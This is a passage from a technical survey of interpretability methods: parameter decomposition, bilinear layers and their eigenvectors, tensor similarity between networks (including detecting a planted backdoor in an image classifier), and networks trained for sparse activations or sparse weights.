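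Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on toy networks whose mechanisms they mostly knew. One network stored 40 features in 10 dimensions, and the method recovered all 40 directions almost perfectly, with lengths within a few percent of the true ones. The attribution-based method had made similar components about 10% too short.

The network with 50 neurons was a harder test because each function used several neurons and each neuron served several functions. The method split W_in into 100 components, one per function, and each component used the same neurons that the original network used for that function. It treated W_out as a single large mechanism active on every input. The attribution-based method had divided W_out into 100 parts, which Bushnaq and colleagues now blame on a bad choice of k. They were originally unsure which answer was right, so W_out is weaker evidence of recovery than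 W_in. The method also found components that belonged together across two and three layers, though the researchers did the grouping themselves.

### From toy networks to language models

Random multipliers test only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) adds an adversary that uses gradients to search for the combination that changes the output most. The adversary can shrink only components that the method has marked as unimportant, so if the decomposition is good, the output should change little. Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), as the method is called, also penalises components that are important on many inputs and tracks any difference between the components' sum and the original weights.

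Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to all 24 weight matrices in the attention blocks and GELU MLPs of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 components remained in use, and on average 205 of them mattered at each token position. The table shows the model's prediction error with different sets of components. The last column gives the fraction of its training compute at which the original model had the same error.

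| Components used | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones shrunk at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The components add up to nearly the original model, but the few that are supposed to matter on each input perform only as well as a much less trained model. The decomposition also withstood only a weak adversary. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search and 25 after 160 steps, by which point the output was useless. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not be desirable, but they agree that the decomposition is "not at all robust" to the longer search.

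Many of the components nevertheless respond to recognisable kinds of text, and the researchers used their understanding of some components to edit the model by hand. Some components seemed to have two unrelated functions, depending on whether the input pointed along q_c or in the opposite direction.

Larger models have required a looser method. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) trains components to reproduce the output of a single matrix rather than of the whole model. A sparse set of activation features, learned at the same time, determines which components are active. The paper decomposes all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small and one matrix each in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 8B.

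To test whether components had a clear meaning, they showed a language model four examples on which a component was active and one from another component, and asked it to find the odd one out. Random guessing would score 0.20.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues' method | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder applied to one matrix | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
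| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

VPD did no better than guessing on the two larger models, but Cao and colleagues trained it on one matrix at a time, whereas its inventors had decomposed a whole model together. Cao and colleagues' own method drops two of VPD's central requirements, that the components add up to the weights and that the output is preserved under ablations. Adding these requirements gave mixed or worse results. Their method has been applied to an 8-billion-parameter model, but only to one attention matrix and without the properties that made parameter decomposition attractive. The largest language model decomposed with those properties is still the one with 67 million parameters.

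In GPT-2 small, the looser method does give readable accounts of some MLP computations. In layer 7, for example, a component of W_in responds to names such as NBC, ABC and Fox. It interacts most strongly with a component of W_out that is active in news contexts generally, so the MLP seems to map the names of broadcasters to the broader topic of news.

### Data, exactness and cost

| | Transcoders | Polynomial fits | Parameter decomposition |
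|---|---|---|---|
| Use of data | Learn from the model's activations on text | Need only a mean and covariance, if the inputs are Gaussian | Learn from data which components matter on each input |
| What is exact | The output on one prompt, once error terms are added | Nothing, but the fit is the best possible for the assumed inputs | The weights, once any leftover difference is added |
| Main cost | Training up to 30 million features | Up to the sixth power of the input width for a quadratic | Many masked runs of the whole model, plus the adversary's search |
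| Largest use described above | Claude 3.5 Haiku | A one-layer MNIST classifier | A four-layer language model, or single matrices in larger ones |

Polynomial fits depend least on the data, but this is useful only if the inputs are close to Gaussian. For other inputs, Belrose and Rigg recommend further training on samples, which makes the fit depend on the data again. Parameter decomposition is tied to the original weights, so unlike Olah's transcoder, it can't add a mechanism that the weights don't contain. But it can still be wrong about when a component matters, especially on text unlike its training data.

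Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four MLPs in their model. VPD increased the model's loss less at the same level of sparsity, whether they counted active components or active parameters. Much of this advantage came from the training objective, because VPD is trained to preserve the model's final output, while transcoders are normally trained to match each MLP separately. When the researchers trained the transcoders on the final output too, VPD no longer did consistently better. However, VPD was more robust than the transcoders under test conditions that differed from its training.

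The methods also leave different parts of the problem unsolved. A transcoder gives every pair of features a fixed connection, but it replaces the MLP's neurons with units that may work differently. Parameter decomposition keeps the original neurons, so a component of W_in can affect a component of W_out only through the GELUs. The strength of that effect still varies with the input. A quadratic fit makes the interactions between inputs explicit but loses the thresholds. A later section describes another approach, which uses "bridges" to connect an ordinary model to a sparse one that is easier to read.

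## Bilinear layers: networks that can be read from their weights

A bilinear layer is a gated linear unit without the activation function, so a quadratic formula describes it exactly:

y = P((Wx) ⊙ (Vx))

W and V each map the input x to the hidden layer, and P maps the elementwise product of Wx and Vx to the output. In 2023 Sharkey proposed bilinear layers as a more interpretable replacement for standard MLPs. A later section covers their performance.

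### Interaction matrices

Write w_a and v_a for row a of W and of V. Hidden neuron a is then

h_a = (w_a · x)(v_a · x) = Σ_jk w_aj v_ak x_j x_k

Each output is a weighted sum of the neurons, so

y_i = Σ_jk B_ijk x_j x_k, where B_ijk = Σ_a P_ia w_aj v_ak

B is a third-order tensor, an array with three indices. The entry B_ijk is the coefficient of x_j x_k in output i. These coefficients are the same for every input, whereas the effective matrix of a ReLU layer depends on which neurons the input activates.

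The tensor can be large. With 512 inputs, 512 outputs and 2,048 hidden neurons, the three weight matrices have 3.1 million entries and B has 134 million. Analysts therefore usually study one output direction u at a time, such as the direction that raises a classifier's logit for the digit 3:

u · y = xᵀQx, where Q = Σ_i u_i B_i

Here B_i is the matrix of coefficients for output i, and Q is the interaction matrix for the direction u.

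Q has separate entries for x1·x2 and x2·x1, although these products are equal. Entries of 5 and −1 have the same effect as 2 and 2, so replacing every such pair with its average doesn't change the output. This gives the symmetric part of Q, ½(Q + Qᵀ). The rest, ½(Q − Qᵀ), contributes zero for every x.

A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues λ_i and orthogonal eigenvectors e_i, which we can take to have length 1. The output then splits into separate terms:

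u · y = λ_1 (e_1 · x)² + λ_2 (e_2 · x)² + …

A term with a positive eigenvalue can only raise the output, and one with a negative eigenvalue can only lower it. The square also makes e_i and −e_i interchangeable. An input can produce a large term by matching either the positive or the negative entries of an eigenvector, but if it matches both equally, their contributions cancel.

The product y = x1·x2 is the simplest example. One hidden neuron with w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1) computes it, and the symmetric interaction matrix has 0 on the diagonal and ½ in the two other places. Its eigenvalues are ½ and −½, with eigenvectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. The terms add up to the original product:

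½ · (x1 + x2)²/2 − ½ · (x1 − x2)²/2 = ¼[(x1 + x2)² − (x1 − x2)²] = x1·x2

For x1 = 3 and x2 = 2, this is 6.25 − 0.25 = 6. If x2 is 0 instead, both terms have size 2.25 and cancel. A pair of eigenvalues with similar sizes and opposite signs therefore indicates an AND-like interaction. In a ReLU neuron, such an interaction would depend on the threshold.

Biases fit into the same scheme if one appends a constant 1 to the input. The interaction matrix of the neuron (w · x + b)(v · x + c) then has an extra row and column for its linear and constant terms.

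The scheme also extends to attention. In a one-layer transformer, the MLP's input is the current token's embedding plus the output of each attention head. Sharkey expanded the product of two such sums, which gives (H + 1)² groups of terms for H heads, or 81 for eight heads. Apart from the attention weights, the coefficients in each group are fixed. In their earlier paper, Pearce and colleagues used these coefficients to study how a one-layer model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, predicts quotation marks. For one attention head, 99 of the 100 largest coefficients paired an earlier verb of speaking, such as "say" or "whisper", with a comma or colon at the current position.

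### Eigenvectors of digits

In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) trained an MNIST classifier with one bilinear layer. They used each digit's logit as the output direction and traced the eigenvectors back to the pixels, so that each eigenvector could be viewed as an image. Only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues per digit were far from zero.

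Many of the leading eigenvectors were recognisable. For the digit 5, the two strongest positive eigenvectors detected the horizontal top stroke at slightly different heights, and the next two detected the lower part. The negative ones were harder to interpret, but generally matched strokes that a 5 should not have, such as an upward curve in the top right. In the earlier paper, keeping only ten eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by less than 1%.

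The eigenvectors can also explain single predictions. For one badly drawn 5, the positive terms supported 5, 6 and 8 about equally, and the network chose 5 because the negative terms lowered the logit for 5 least. The network also mistook a 2 for a 7 because the digit's flat top and steep slant matched the leading eigenvector for 7 better than the eigenvectors for 2.

When Pearce and colleagues trained networks of the same size from different random starts, the top eigenvectors had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. Similarities were lower between networks of very different sizes. In the earlier paper, they were only 0.5 to 0.6 between a network of width 30 and one of width 300, though some of the matching images still looked alike.

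How readable the images are depends on training. Without regularisation, many eigenvectors put large weights on pixels near the edge of the image, where digits rarely have ink. Adding random noise to the training images removed most of these weights, and weight decay reduced the number of important eigenvectors. Even the less readable images are useful, because people can use them to detect overfitting without test data.

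To test whether the recognisable images matter to what the network does, Pearce and colleagues used them to build adversarial masks, fixed patterns that cause misclassification when added to an image. Eigenvectors for different digits overlap, so adding one directly would be imprecise. Instead, the researchers took ten eigenvectors and calculated a pattern whose dot product was 1 with the chosen one and 0 with the other nine.

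Masks for the digit 3 lowered the network's accuracy and caused it to misclassify other digits as 3, both much more than the same masks with shuffled pixels did. In a network trained without noise, a mask worked even when it covered only edge pixels that fewer than 1% of images use. Building the masks took no training and no runs of the network, so their success is good evidence that the eigenvectors describe what the network responds to.

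### One puzzle, two networks

One task allows a direct comparison with a standard network. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper published a small convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole image. It sorted MNIST images into two classes by a secret rule, and Casper challenged others to recover it. His hints included a picture of a 1.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023), in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges EIS VII*, solved the puzzle in several steps:

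1. They ran the dataset through the network and plotted the activations of its last hidden layer, which has 200 neurons, along their two main directions of variation. The points formed a V, with one class at the corner and the other along the two arms.
2. They generated images that strongly activated each neuron. Many looked like a 1 or like a 1 with its colours inverted.
3. They added Casper's picture to the plot, and it landed at the far end of one arm. The most extreme image on the other arm was a 0, which led nowhere. But an inverted copy of Casper's picture fitted that arm perfectly.
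4. They tried several measures of similarity until one separated the classes.

The rule they found subtracts 0.5 from each pixel of Casper's picture, then takes the dot product s of the result and an image. It puts the image in one class if s is between −17,305 and −7,762, and in the other class otherwise. The rule matched the network's labels on 96.2% of images.

They also checked how the network applied the rule. By their account, 48 neurons detected the 1, 31 detected the inverted 1 and the other 121 did nothing. Zero ablation gave confusing results because the neurons for the inverted 1 had a baseline below zero, so they set neurons to their lowest value in the dataset instead. Disabling the neurons for the inverted 1 this way reduced the network to chance on images resembling the inverted 1 but had little effect on images resembling the 1. In a stricter test, they replaced every neuron's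 activation with one from an image that their explanation treated as equivalent, which preserved 93% to 94% of the labels. Casper confirmed that the rule was correct.

Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task and used the difference between its two logits as the output direction. One eigenvalue was large and positive, and the others were close to zero. The eigenvector for the large eigenvalue had positive weights where an image resembles the target 1 and negative weights where it resembles the inverted version. Since the image's projection onto this eigenvector is squared, either match raises the output. The rule was therefore visible in a single eigenvector, without using the dataset or Casper's picture.

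This is an impressive difference in effort, but the task suits a bilinear layer unusually well. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's rule is equivalent to checking whether

(s + 12,533.5)² > 4,771.5²

The left side is the square of a dot product plus a constant, which is what one eigenvector computes once the network has biases. The original network needed two groups of neurons to do the same thing. Pearce and colleagues already knew the answer, however. Biases also mattered more here than in their other experiments, because without them the network learned patterns that generalised poorly.

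The method can't run on Casper's network, which is not bilinear. The eigenvector explains how a different network learned the same rule, so it can't replace the analysis of the 48 and 31 neurons. The MNIST puzzle was also the easier of Casper's two. The other used a one-layer transformer. Casper (2023) reports in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explained how the transformer worked but argued that recovering its labelling rule from the model was not tractable.

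### A negation circuit

In a shallow classifier, the logits are natural output directions to study. In the middle of a language model, the choice is less obvious, so Pearce and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders and used the learned features as directions. They did this on a six-layer bilinear transformer with about 33 million parameters, also trained on TinyStories.

One output feature was active on words such as "not" and "never" and made words such as "good" and "safe" more likely. Its strongest interactions were between two groups of input features, one for negation and one that made words such as "bad" more likely. Features in either group had almost no interaction with themselves, so the output feature needed both groups to be active. A "not" therefore shifts the prediction towards something good when the context suggests something bad.

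The feature's interaction matrix had two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. A pair with opposite signs and similar size is the pattern of a product of two inputs, x1·x2. A sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, so their terms cancel, but adding a negation feature activates the eigenvector with the positive eigenvalue much more strongly. The sum of the two terms had a 0.66 correlation with the feature's actual activation, or 0.76 at large activations.

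Pearce and colleagues say that they cherry-picked this circuit, but they also measured how well a few eigenvectors predict the activations of other features. They used the six-layer model and two larger ones, with 162 and 335 million parameters, trained on web text. Predictions from a single eigenvector had an average correlation of about 0.65 with a feature's activation. With two eigenvectors, the correlation was above 0.75 for most features, so the predictions explained at least 56% of the variance.

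These figures cover only inputs on which the feature was active, and the correlations were generally lower on other inputs. The correlations also depend on the autoencoder. In one layer of the largest model, training the autoencoder for 16 times as long raised the average correlation with two eigenvectors from 0.17 to 0.59, while its reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. So two autoencoders with similar reconstruction errors can give very different impressions of how simple the layer is.

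The autoencoders also bring back the dependence on data. The interaction matrix for a direction u follows from the weights alone, but u was chosen using activations on text. If the autoencoder has no feature for some rare behaviour, nobody will compute the corresponding matrix.

Output directions can also be computed from the tensor B itself. After B is rearranged into a matrix with a row for each output and a column for each pair of inputs, singular value decomposition finds the output directions with the strongest overall interactions. In the MNIST network, the first direction separated digits with a prominent vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a prominent horizontal one (mainly 5). Less important directions were harder to describe, and Pearce and colleagues did not find the results more interpretable than those for individual digits.

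### Stacking layers

The output of a bilinear layer is a polynomial of degree 2 in its inputs. A second layer multiplies such outputs together, which gives degree 4, and L layers give degree 2^L. Ten layers can produce products of 1,024 inputs. If each layer also receives a constant input, the network can produce terms of every lower degree too.

In their earlier paper, Pearce and colleagues decomposed deep networks one layer at a time. They started with a logit, found the last layer's eigenvectors, and used each one as an output direction for the layer before. In a two-layer MNIST network, each digit typically had one strong positive and one strong negative eigenvector in the second layer. For the digit 6, the positive one responded to sharp lines specific to a 6, and the negative one responded to vague 6-like shapes. The researchers suggest this pairing helps the network reject lookalikes,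 which match the vague shape but not the sharp lines.

However, the number of eigenvectors grows exponentially with depth. At a width of 300, two layers give 90,000 first-layer eigenvectors per digit, and three give 27 million.

Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, avoid this growth by choosing one set of directions for each hidden layer. Their algorithm has three steps:

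1. Going from input to output, it rewrites each layer in an orthogonal form and moves the remainder into the next layer. The network still computes the same function.
2. Going back from output to input, it ranks each hidden layer's directions by how much they contribute to the tensor of the whole network.
3. It removes the lowest-ranked directions.

They tested the algorithm on a three-layer network that reads digits from photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset). It could remove about 70% of the hidden dimensions without reducing the network's accuracy of about 85%. When they analysed each layer separately, the layers seemed to use between 83 and 229 effective dimensions. The global ranking reduced this to between 2 and 13. Later layers may barely use directions that look important within one layer.

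The decomposition also showed that the first two layers were nearly linear. About 90% of the size of their interaction matrices came from products with the constant input, which amount to weighted sums. This let Dooms and colleagues trace the last layer's eigenvectors back to the pixels almost as in a one-layer network, and the results looked like typical digits. But because these two layers were nearly linear, the experiment did not test the method on complicated interactions across several layers. Dooms and colleagues expect deeper models to be harder to interpret.

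Computing time grows with the fourth power of the width, and memory grows with the third power. At a width of 4,096, one layer's tensor would have about 69 billion entries.

Ordinary attention is not a polynomial because it applies softmax to its scores. Bilinear attention replaces softmax with the product of two sets of scores. Each score is a query times a key, so it has degree 2, and the product of two scores has degree 4. Multiplying by the value vectors raises the degree to 5. An attention layer followed by a bilinear MLP has degree 10, and two such pairs have degree 100. The full tensor would be too large to construct, but the layers' weights represent it compactly.

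### Comparing networks through their tensors

An exact formula also makes it possible to compare two networks without running them. Comparing the raw weights doesn't work well, since reordering the hidden neurons changes the weight matrices but not the function. The symmetric form of B avoids this problem for a single bilinear layer, because two layers compute the same function only if their symmetric tensors are equal.

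Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, use this fact to define tensor similarity. For two networks f and g, it is

sim(f, g) = E[f(x) · g(x)] / √(E[f(x) · f(x)] · E[g(x) · g(x)])

where E is the average over inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution. For polynomials, one can calculate these averages exactly from the weights. The similarity ranges from −1 to 1, and equals 1 only if one function is a positive multiple of the other.

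For example, let f = x1·x2 and g = x1·x2 + x1·x3. If x3 is 0 in all the available data, the two functions give identical outputs, so no test on that data can distinguish them. But E[f·g] = 1, E[f·f] = 1 and E[g·g] = 2, so their tensor similarity is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

For deeper networks, the method works through the layers one at a time and never builds the full tensor. To keep the computation manageable, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues correct for symmetry only within each layer, which weakens the guarantee. For example, one two-layer network could compute x1²·x2² by squaring x1·x2, and another by multiplying x1² by x2². Their basic layer-by-layer formula gives these two networks a similarity of 0. Deep networks with a low similarity score may therefore still compute the same function, but through different intermediate steps.

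#### Modular addition

One of their experiments returns to modular addition, where a bilinear layer can compute products such as cos ka · cos kb directly. One row of W can hold the cosines for a, and the same row of V the cosines for b. For each frequency, four neurons are enough:

| Hidden neuron | Output weight to answer c |
|---|---|
| cos ka · cos kb | cos kc |
| sin ka · sin kb | −cos kc |
| sin ka · cos kb | sin kc |
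| cos ka · sin kb | sin kc |

Their weighted sum is exactly cos(k(a + b − c)). The ReLU network in the earlier section used over a hundred neurons for one frequency and only approximated this function.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a bilinear layer with 64 hidden neurons on addition modulo 113 and compared checkpoints from across training. The checkpoints fell into three groups, corresponding to the initial state, memorisation and the final solution. The network kept changing after reaching perfect accuracy on unseen sums, and its frequencies settled only near the end of training. The similarity scores show when the network changed, but the researchers still needed the Fourier analysis from earlier work to work out what it had learned.

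#### A hidden backdoor

Another experiment gave an SVHN classifier a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular trigger. The researchers continued training the classifier on data in which 10% of the images had a small black diamond in the corner and were labelled 9. The network then classified 96% of images with the diamond as a 9. Its accuracy on clean test images was 81%, so ordinary testing gave no sign of the attack.

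They then measured how clearly each method separated checkpoints from before the attack from those after it. The score is the average similarity within the two groups minus the average similarity between them.

| Measure | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, all outputs | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for 9 only | 0.43 |

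Comparing outputs on images containing the diamond worked best but requires knowing the trigger. Tensor similarity needed no images and gave its clearest signal for the class under attack.

The test requires a trusted earlier version of the network for comparison. It shows that something has changed and which output is affected, but not what the trigger is or whether the change is harmful. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments give stronger evidence for detecting changes than for finding the components responsible. Averaging over random inputs catches behaviour that the test data would miss, but it gives just as much weight to differences on meaningless inputs that no user would supply.

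The largest test used a two-layer language model with bilinear attention, no MLPs and 2.9 million parameters. Tensor similarity divided its training into distinct stages, while the other measures mostly just separated the earliest checkpoints from the rest.

### What eigenvectors can hide

An interaction matrix with distinct eigenvalues has only one set of eigenvectors, up to sign. This avoids having to choose among many equally faithful circuits, but the eigenvectors may still not be the right units of explanation.

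One reason is that the eigenvectors of an interaction matrix must be orthogonal, even if the features behind it overlap. Suppose a layer computes (a · x)² + (b · x)², where a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8) are two meaningful directions. The eigenvectors point along a + b and a − b, with eigenvalues 1.6 and 0.4, so neither matches a or b. Other pairs of directions give the same matrix, so we can't tell from the weights which pair a person would find meaningful, even though the weights determine the function completely.

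An eigenvector can also have several meanings. In the one-layer TinyStories model, the top positive eigenvector for the word "swim" responded both to phrases such as "love to", which a verb can follow, and to text about putting on clothes, where "swim" begins "swimsuit". Because of the square, an eigenvector also responds in the same way to opposite patterns. For the digit 1, the positive and negative parts of some eigenvectors matched strokes with different slants.

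A learned dictionary can use directions that aren't orthogonal. In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) train an autoencoder whose features are quadratic functions of a model's activations. Many features can share the same directions. In the language model Qwen 3.5, one feature was active on years. Another was positive for the word "for" in "for example" and "for instance", and negative for "for" in other contexts. But the dictionary is learned from activations, so unlike the eigenvectors, it depends on the data used to produce them. It also describes how the model represents information rather than how its MLPs compute.

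Normalisation layers cause a separate problem because they divide by a number that depends on the input, so the result is no longer a polynomial. Pearce and colleagues left these layers out of the small models in their earlier paper. Dooms and Gauderis's group divided by an average over many examples, which becomes a constant after training and can be absorbed into the neighbouring weights. In their language model, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues divided the whole sequence by one number, computed from the first token, just before the final matrix.

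Most large transformers instead normalise every token separately before each block. An analyst could freeze the normalisation divisors at their values on one prompt, as attribution graphs do, but the resulting coefficients would apply only to that prompt.

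## Training networks for sparse activations and sparse weights

Bilinear layers make a network easier to analyse by removing the nonlinearity. Another approach keeps a nonlinearity but limits how many neurons can be active at once, or how many connections each neuron has. Both limits discourage superposition, because a feature spread over many neurons needs many active neurons and many weights.

### SoLU and the features it hid

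An early attempt changed only the activation function. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced GELU with

SoLU(x) = x ⊙ softmax(x)

where x is the vector of all the layer's pre-activations. Softmax gives each neuron a share between 0 and 1, and the largest pre-activations take most of the total. SoLU is therefore not elementwise, because a neuron's value depends on the other neurons too.

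| Pre-activations | After SoLU |
|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) |
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02) |

The first two inputs are vectors of the same length. SoLU leaves the first almost intact because it lies along a single neuron, but shrinks the second, which is spread over four neurons, to a quarter of its length. This favors features that align with neurons.

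To test the effect, members of the team examined 60 neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary one at each of five model sizes, without knowing which model a neuron came from. They spent a minute or two looking at the text that most strongly activated each neuron, and counted the neuron as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of those activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers, the share was 42% with SoLU and 33% without.

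These models had an extra component, however. With SoLU alone, a model performed only as well as an ordinary model 30% to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues restored the performance by adding layer normalisation (LN) straight after SoLU. Multiplying a whole vector by a positive constant doesn't change its normalised value, so the denominator of the softmax cancels:

LN(x ⊙ softmax(x)) = LN(x ⊙ eˣ)

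Later layers therefore receive the same values they would from the elementwise function x·eˣ followed by normalisation. If SoLU shrinks a spread-out feature and nothing larger is present, the normalisation enlarges it again. But the researchers inspected the neurons before the normalisation, where such a feature is nearly invisible.

They found signs of this in a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", mainly in descriptions of body parts. One of them sorted about a thousand examples by hand. Among weak activations, unrelated text was much more common after the normalisation than before it. This was an informal check of one neuron, and the sorter knew which examples were which, but it fits the team's suspicion that SoLU made some features easier to read while hiding others.

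Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about their measure of interpretability too, because it used only the strongest activations. A neuron can have one clear meaning when strongly active and several others when weakly active.

### Keeping only a few neurons active

A stricter method sets all but the k largest activations to exactly zero, so that no later rescaling can bring them back. *TopK Language Models* (2025) describes transformers that use this function, called TopK, in selected layers. In October 2026, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, applied it to every MLP of a five-layer model trained on TinyStories:

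MLP(x) = W_out TopK(ReLU(W_in x))

Each layer has 8,192 neurons, of which at most eight are active at any token.

In the interpretability test, a language model described a neuron from its strongest activations, then used the description to predict which of 20 new examples would activate it. Guessing would score 0.5. The sparse model's neurons averaged 0.87, compared with 0.61 for an ordinary model with the same prediction error and 0.67 for one with the same number of neurons. The test is better than SoLU's because it includes examples that don't activate the neuron, but the examples that do are still mostly ones that activate it strongly.

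The circuits were small. The model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98 as the next word after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". Setting every MLP neuron except 11 to zero preserved 95% of that probability, while setting only those 11 to zero preserved 20%. The 11 included neurons for the final words of the prompt, one for a character's hunger and several that promote verbs. On 15 further prompts, the median circuit had 12 neurons. These circuits are not directly comparable with the 200-neuron agreement circuit in Llama, because each explains a single prediction, which is easier than explaining a behaviour across many sentences.

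Unlike ordinary language models, the sparse model also provides a known set of units to compare other methods against. Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder on one of its MLPs and checked how closely each recovered the neurons' output weights. The average cosine similarity was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the autoencoder. This supports using transcoders, but the transcoder's match was far from perfect even with the right number of units and the right sparsity. The researchers also trained an ordinary dense MLP to imitate the sparse one and found that each dense neuron combined about 150 sparse neurons, which directly shows superposition in a model trained on text.

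### Training with most weights at zero

Even with sparse activations, the wiring is still complex because each of the eight active neurons can read from and write to every coordinate, or channel, of the residual stream. To limit the wiring, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained GPT-2-style transformers on Python code with only a small fraction of the weights allowed to be nonzero. They kept the usual GELU activation function.

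After each training step, the procedure keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It keeps all the weights at first, then steadily reduces the fraction it keeps over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. The optimiser still calculates updates for the zeroed weights, so a connection can return if its update is large enough to displace another. The models also mildly limit activations, leaving about a quarter of them nonzero.

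A neuron with only a few connections can't read a concept that is spread over hundreds of residual channels, so weight sparsity encourages the model to put each concept in one channel or a few. It also gives the residual stream a privileged basis, which it lacks in an ordinary transformer, because rotating the stream's coordinates would make the sparse matrices dense. According to *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, the method's main attraction is that it guarantees sparse interactions, without the accidental weights that overlapping features produce. Training these models takes a lot of compute, which the next section covers.

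### Finding circuits with a learned mask

Even a sparse model has far more connections than one behaviour needs. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of Python code. In one, it has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to keep track of whether a variable holds a set or a string, and continue with ".add" or "+=" accordingly.

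For each task they searched for a small circuit. The nodes are single neurons, single attention channels, and single reads from or writes to a residual channel. Each nonzero weight between two nodes is an edge. The search works as follows:

1. Give every node an adjustable number τ. If τ is positive, the node works normally. Otherwise the search mean-ablates it, using its average over the training data.
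2. Adjust all the τ values by gradient descent to minimise the task loss plus a penalty for each node that remains. The on-off switch has no useful slope, so the backward pass uses the slope of a smooth sigmoid curve instead.
3. Rank the nodes by τ and keep just enough of them to reach a target loss, usually 0.15. This corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct continuation.

The same mask applies to all prompts and all token positions. It found much smaller circuits than ranking the nodes by gradient attribution did.

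At any given task loss, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same overall prediction error. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so its nodes were necessary as well as sufficient. However, the main measure of size was the number of edges, which tends to fall in a sparse model even if the number of nodes stays the same. The factor of 16 alone therefore doesn't show that the computation has fewer parts.

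### The string-closing circuit

The clearest example is a circuit with 12 nodes and 9 edges that performs the quotation-mark task almost perfectly. For example, if the code contains an opening bracket followed by a double quotation mark and some text, the model has to produce a double quotation mark to end the string.

1. At the opening mark, two neurons in the first MLP each produce a signal. One signal is positive for both kinds of quotation mark and so detects that a string has opened. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
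2. An attention head in layer 10 uses the detector signal as its key. At the end of the string, the head's query is a positive constant, so the head attends to the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second signal from there to the end of the string. A positive value raises the logit of a double closing mark, and a negative value raises that of a single one.

The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges in total, and the circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could trace such a circuit from the weights without data from the task. They found that some, but not all, of the circuit's nodes had a single meaning across the whole training distribution.

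A circuit for closing nested lists provides a stronger test because it can be used to predict the model's mistakes. The model must choose between one closing bracket and two. An attention head detects opening brackets and averages the signal over all preceding tokens, and a later head checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. If each opening bracket counts as 1, two of them in 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but two in 200 tokens give only 0.01. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one and close it with only one bracket. The intact model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. An unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment also made the model close a flat list with two brackets.

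These are favourable cases, since Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple, spent about a day on each, and removed some leftover nodes by hand. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network, so tracing the circuit without task data would be much harder.

### Bridges to dense models

Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges" to an existing dense model, which they left unchanged, because a circuit in a specially trained model doesn't explain how an existing model works. They placed a bridge before each attention block and each MLP. Each bridge has an encoder that maps the dense model's activations to the sparse model's, and a decoder that does the reverse.

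Training rewards accurate translation between the dense and sparse models in both directions. It also rewards hybrids, which start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other, for producing the same output as the dense model. This encourages the sparse model's computation to match the dense model's at each layer, not just in the final output.

In the main demonstration, both models had four layers. Gao and colleagues calculated how the sparse model's channel for quotation mark type would change if a double mark became a single one. They translated that change through the bridge and added it to the dense model's activations. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

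The results, which the researchers call preliminary, show that a readable channel in the sparse model can identify a direction that controls the dense model's behaviour. The dense model may still compute this direction differently, and the rest of the sparse circuit may have no counterpart in the dense model.

### Small circuits that the original model does not use

In February 2026, Jacob Drori replicated the main results on simple English stories and then examined whether the circuits were faithful. He had reason to doubt this, because earlier work had shown that a learned mask can make even a network with random weights perform well on some image tasks.

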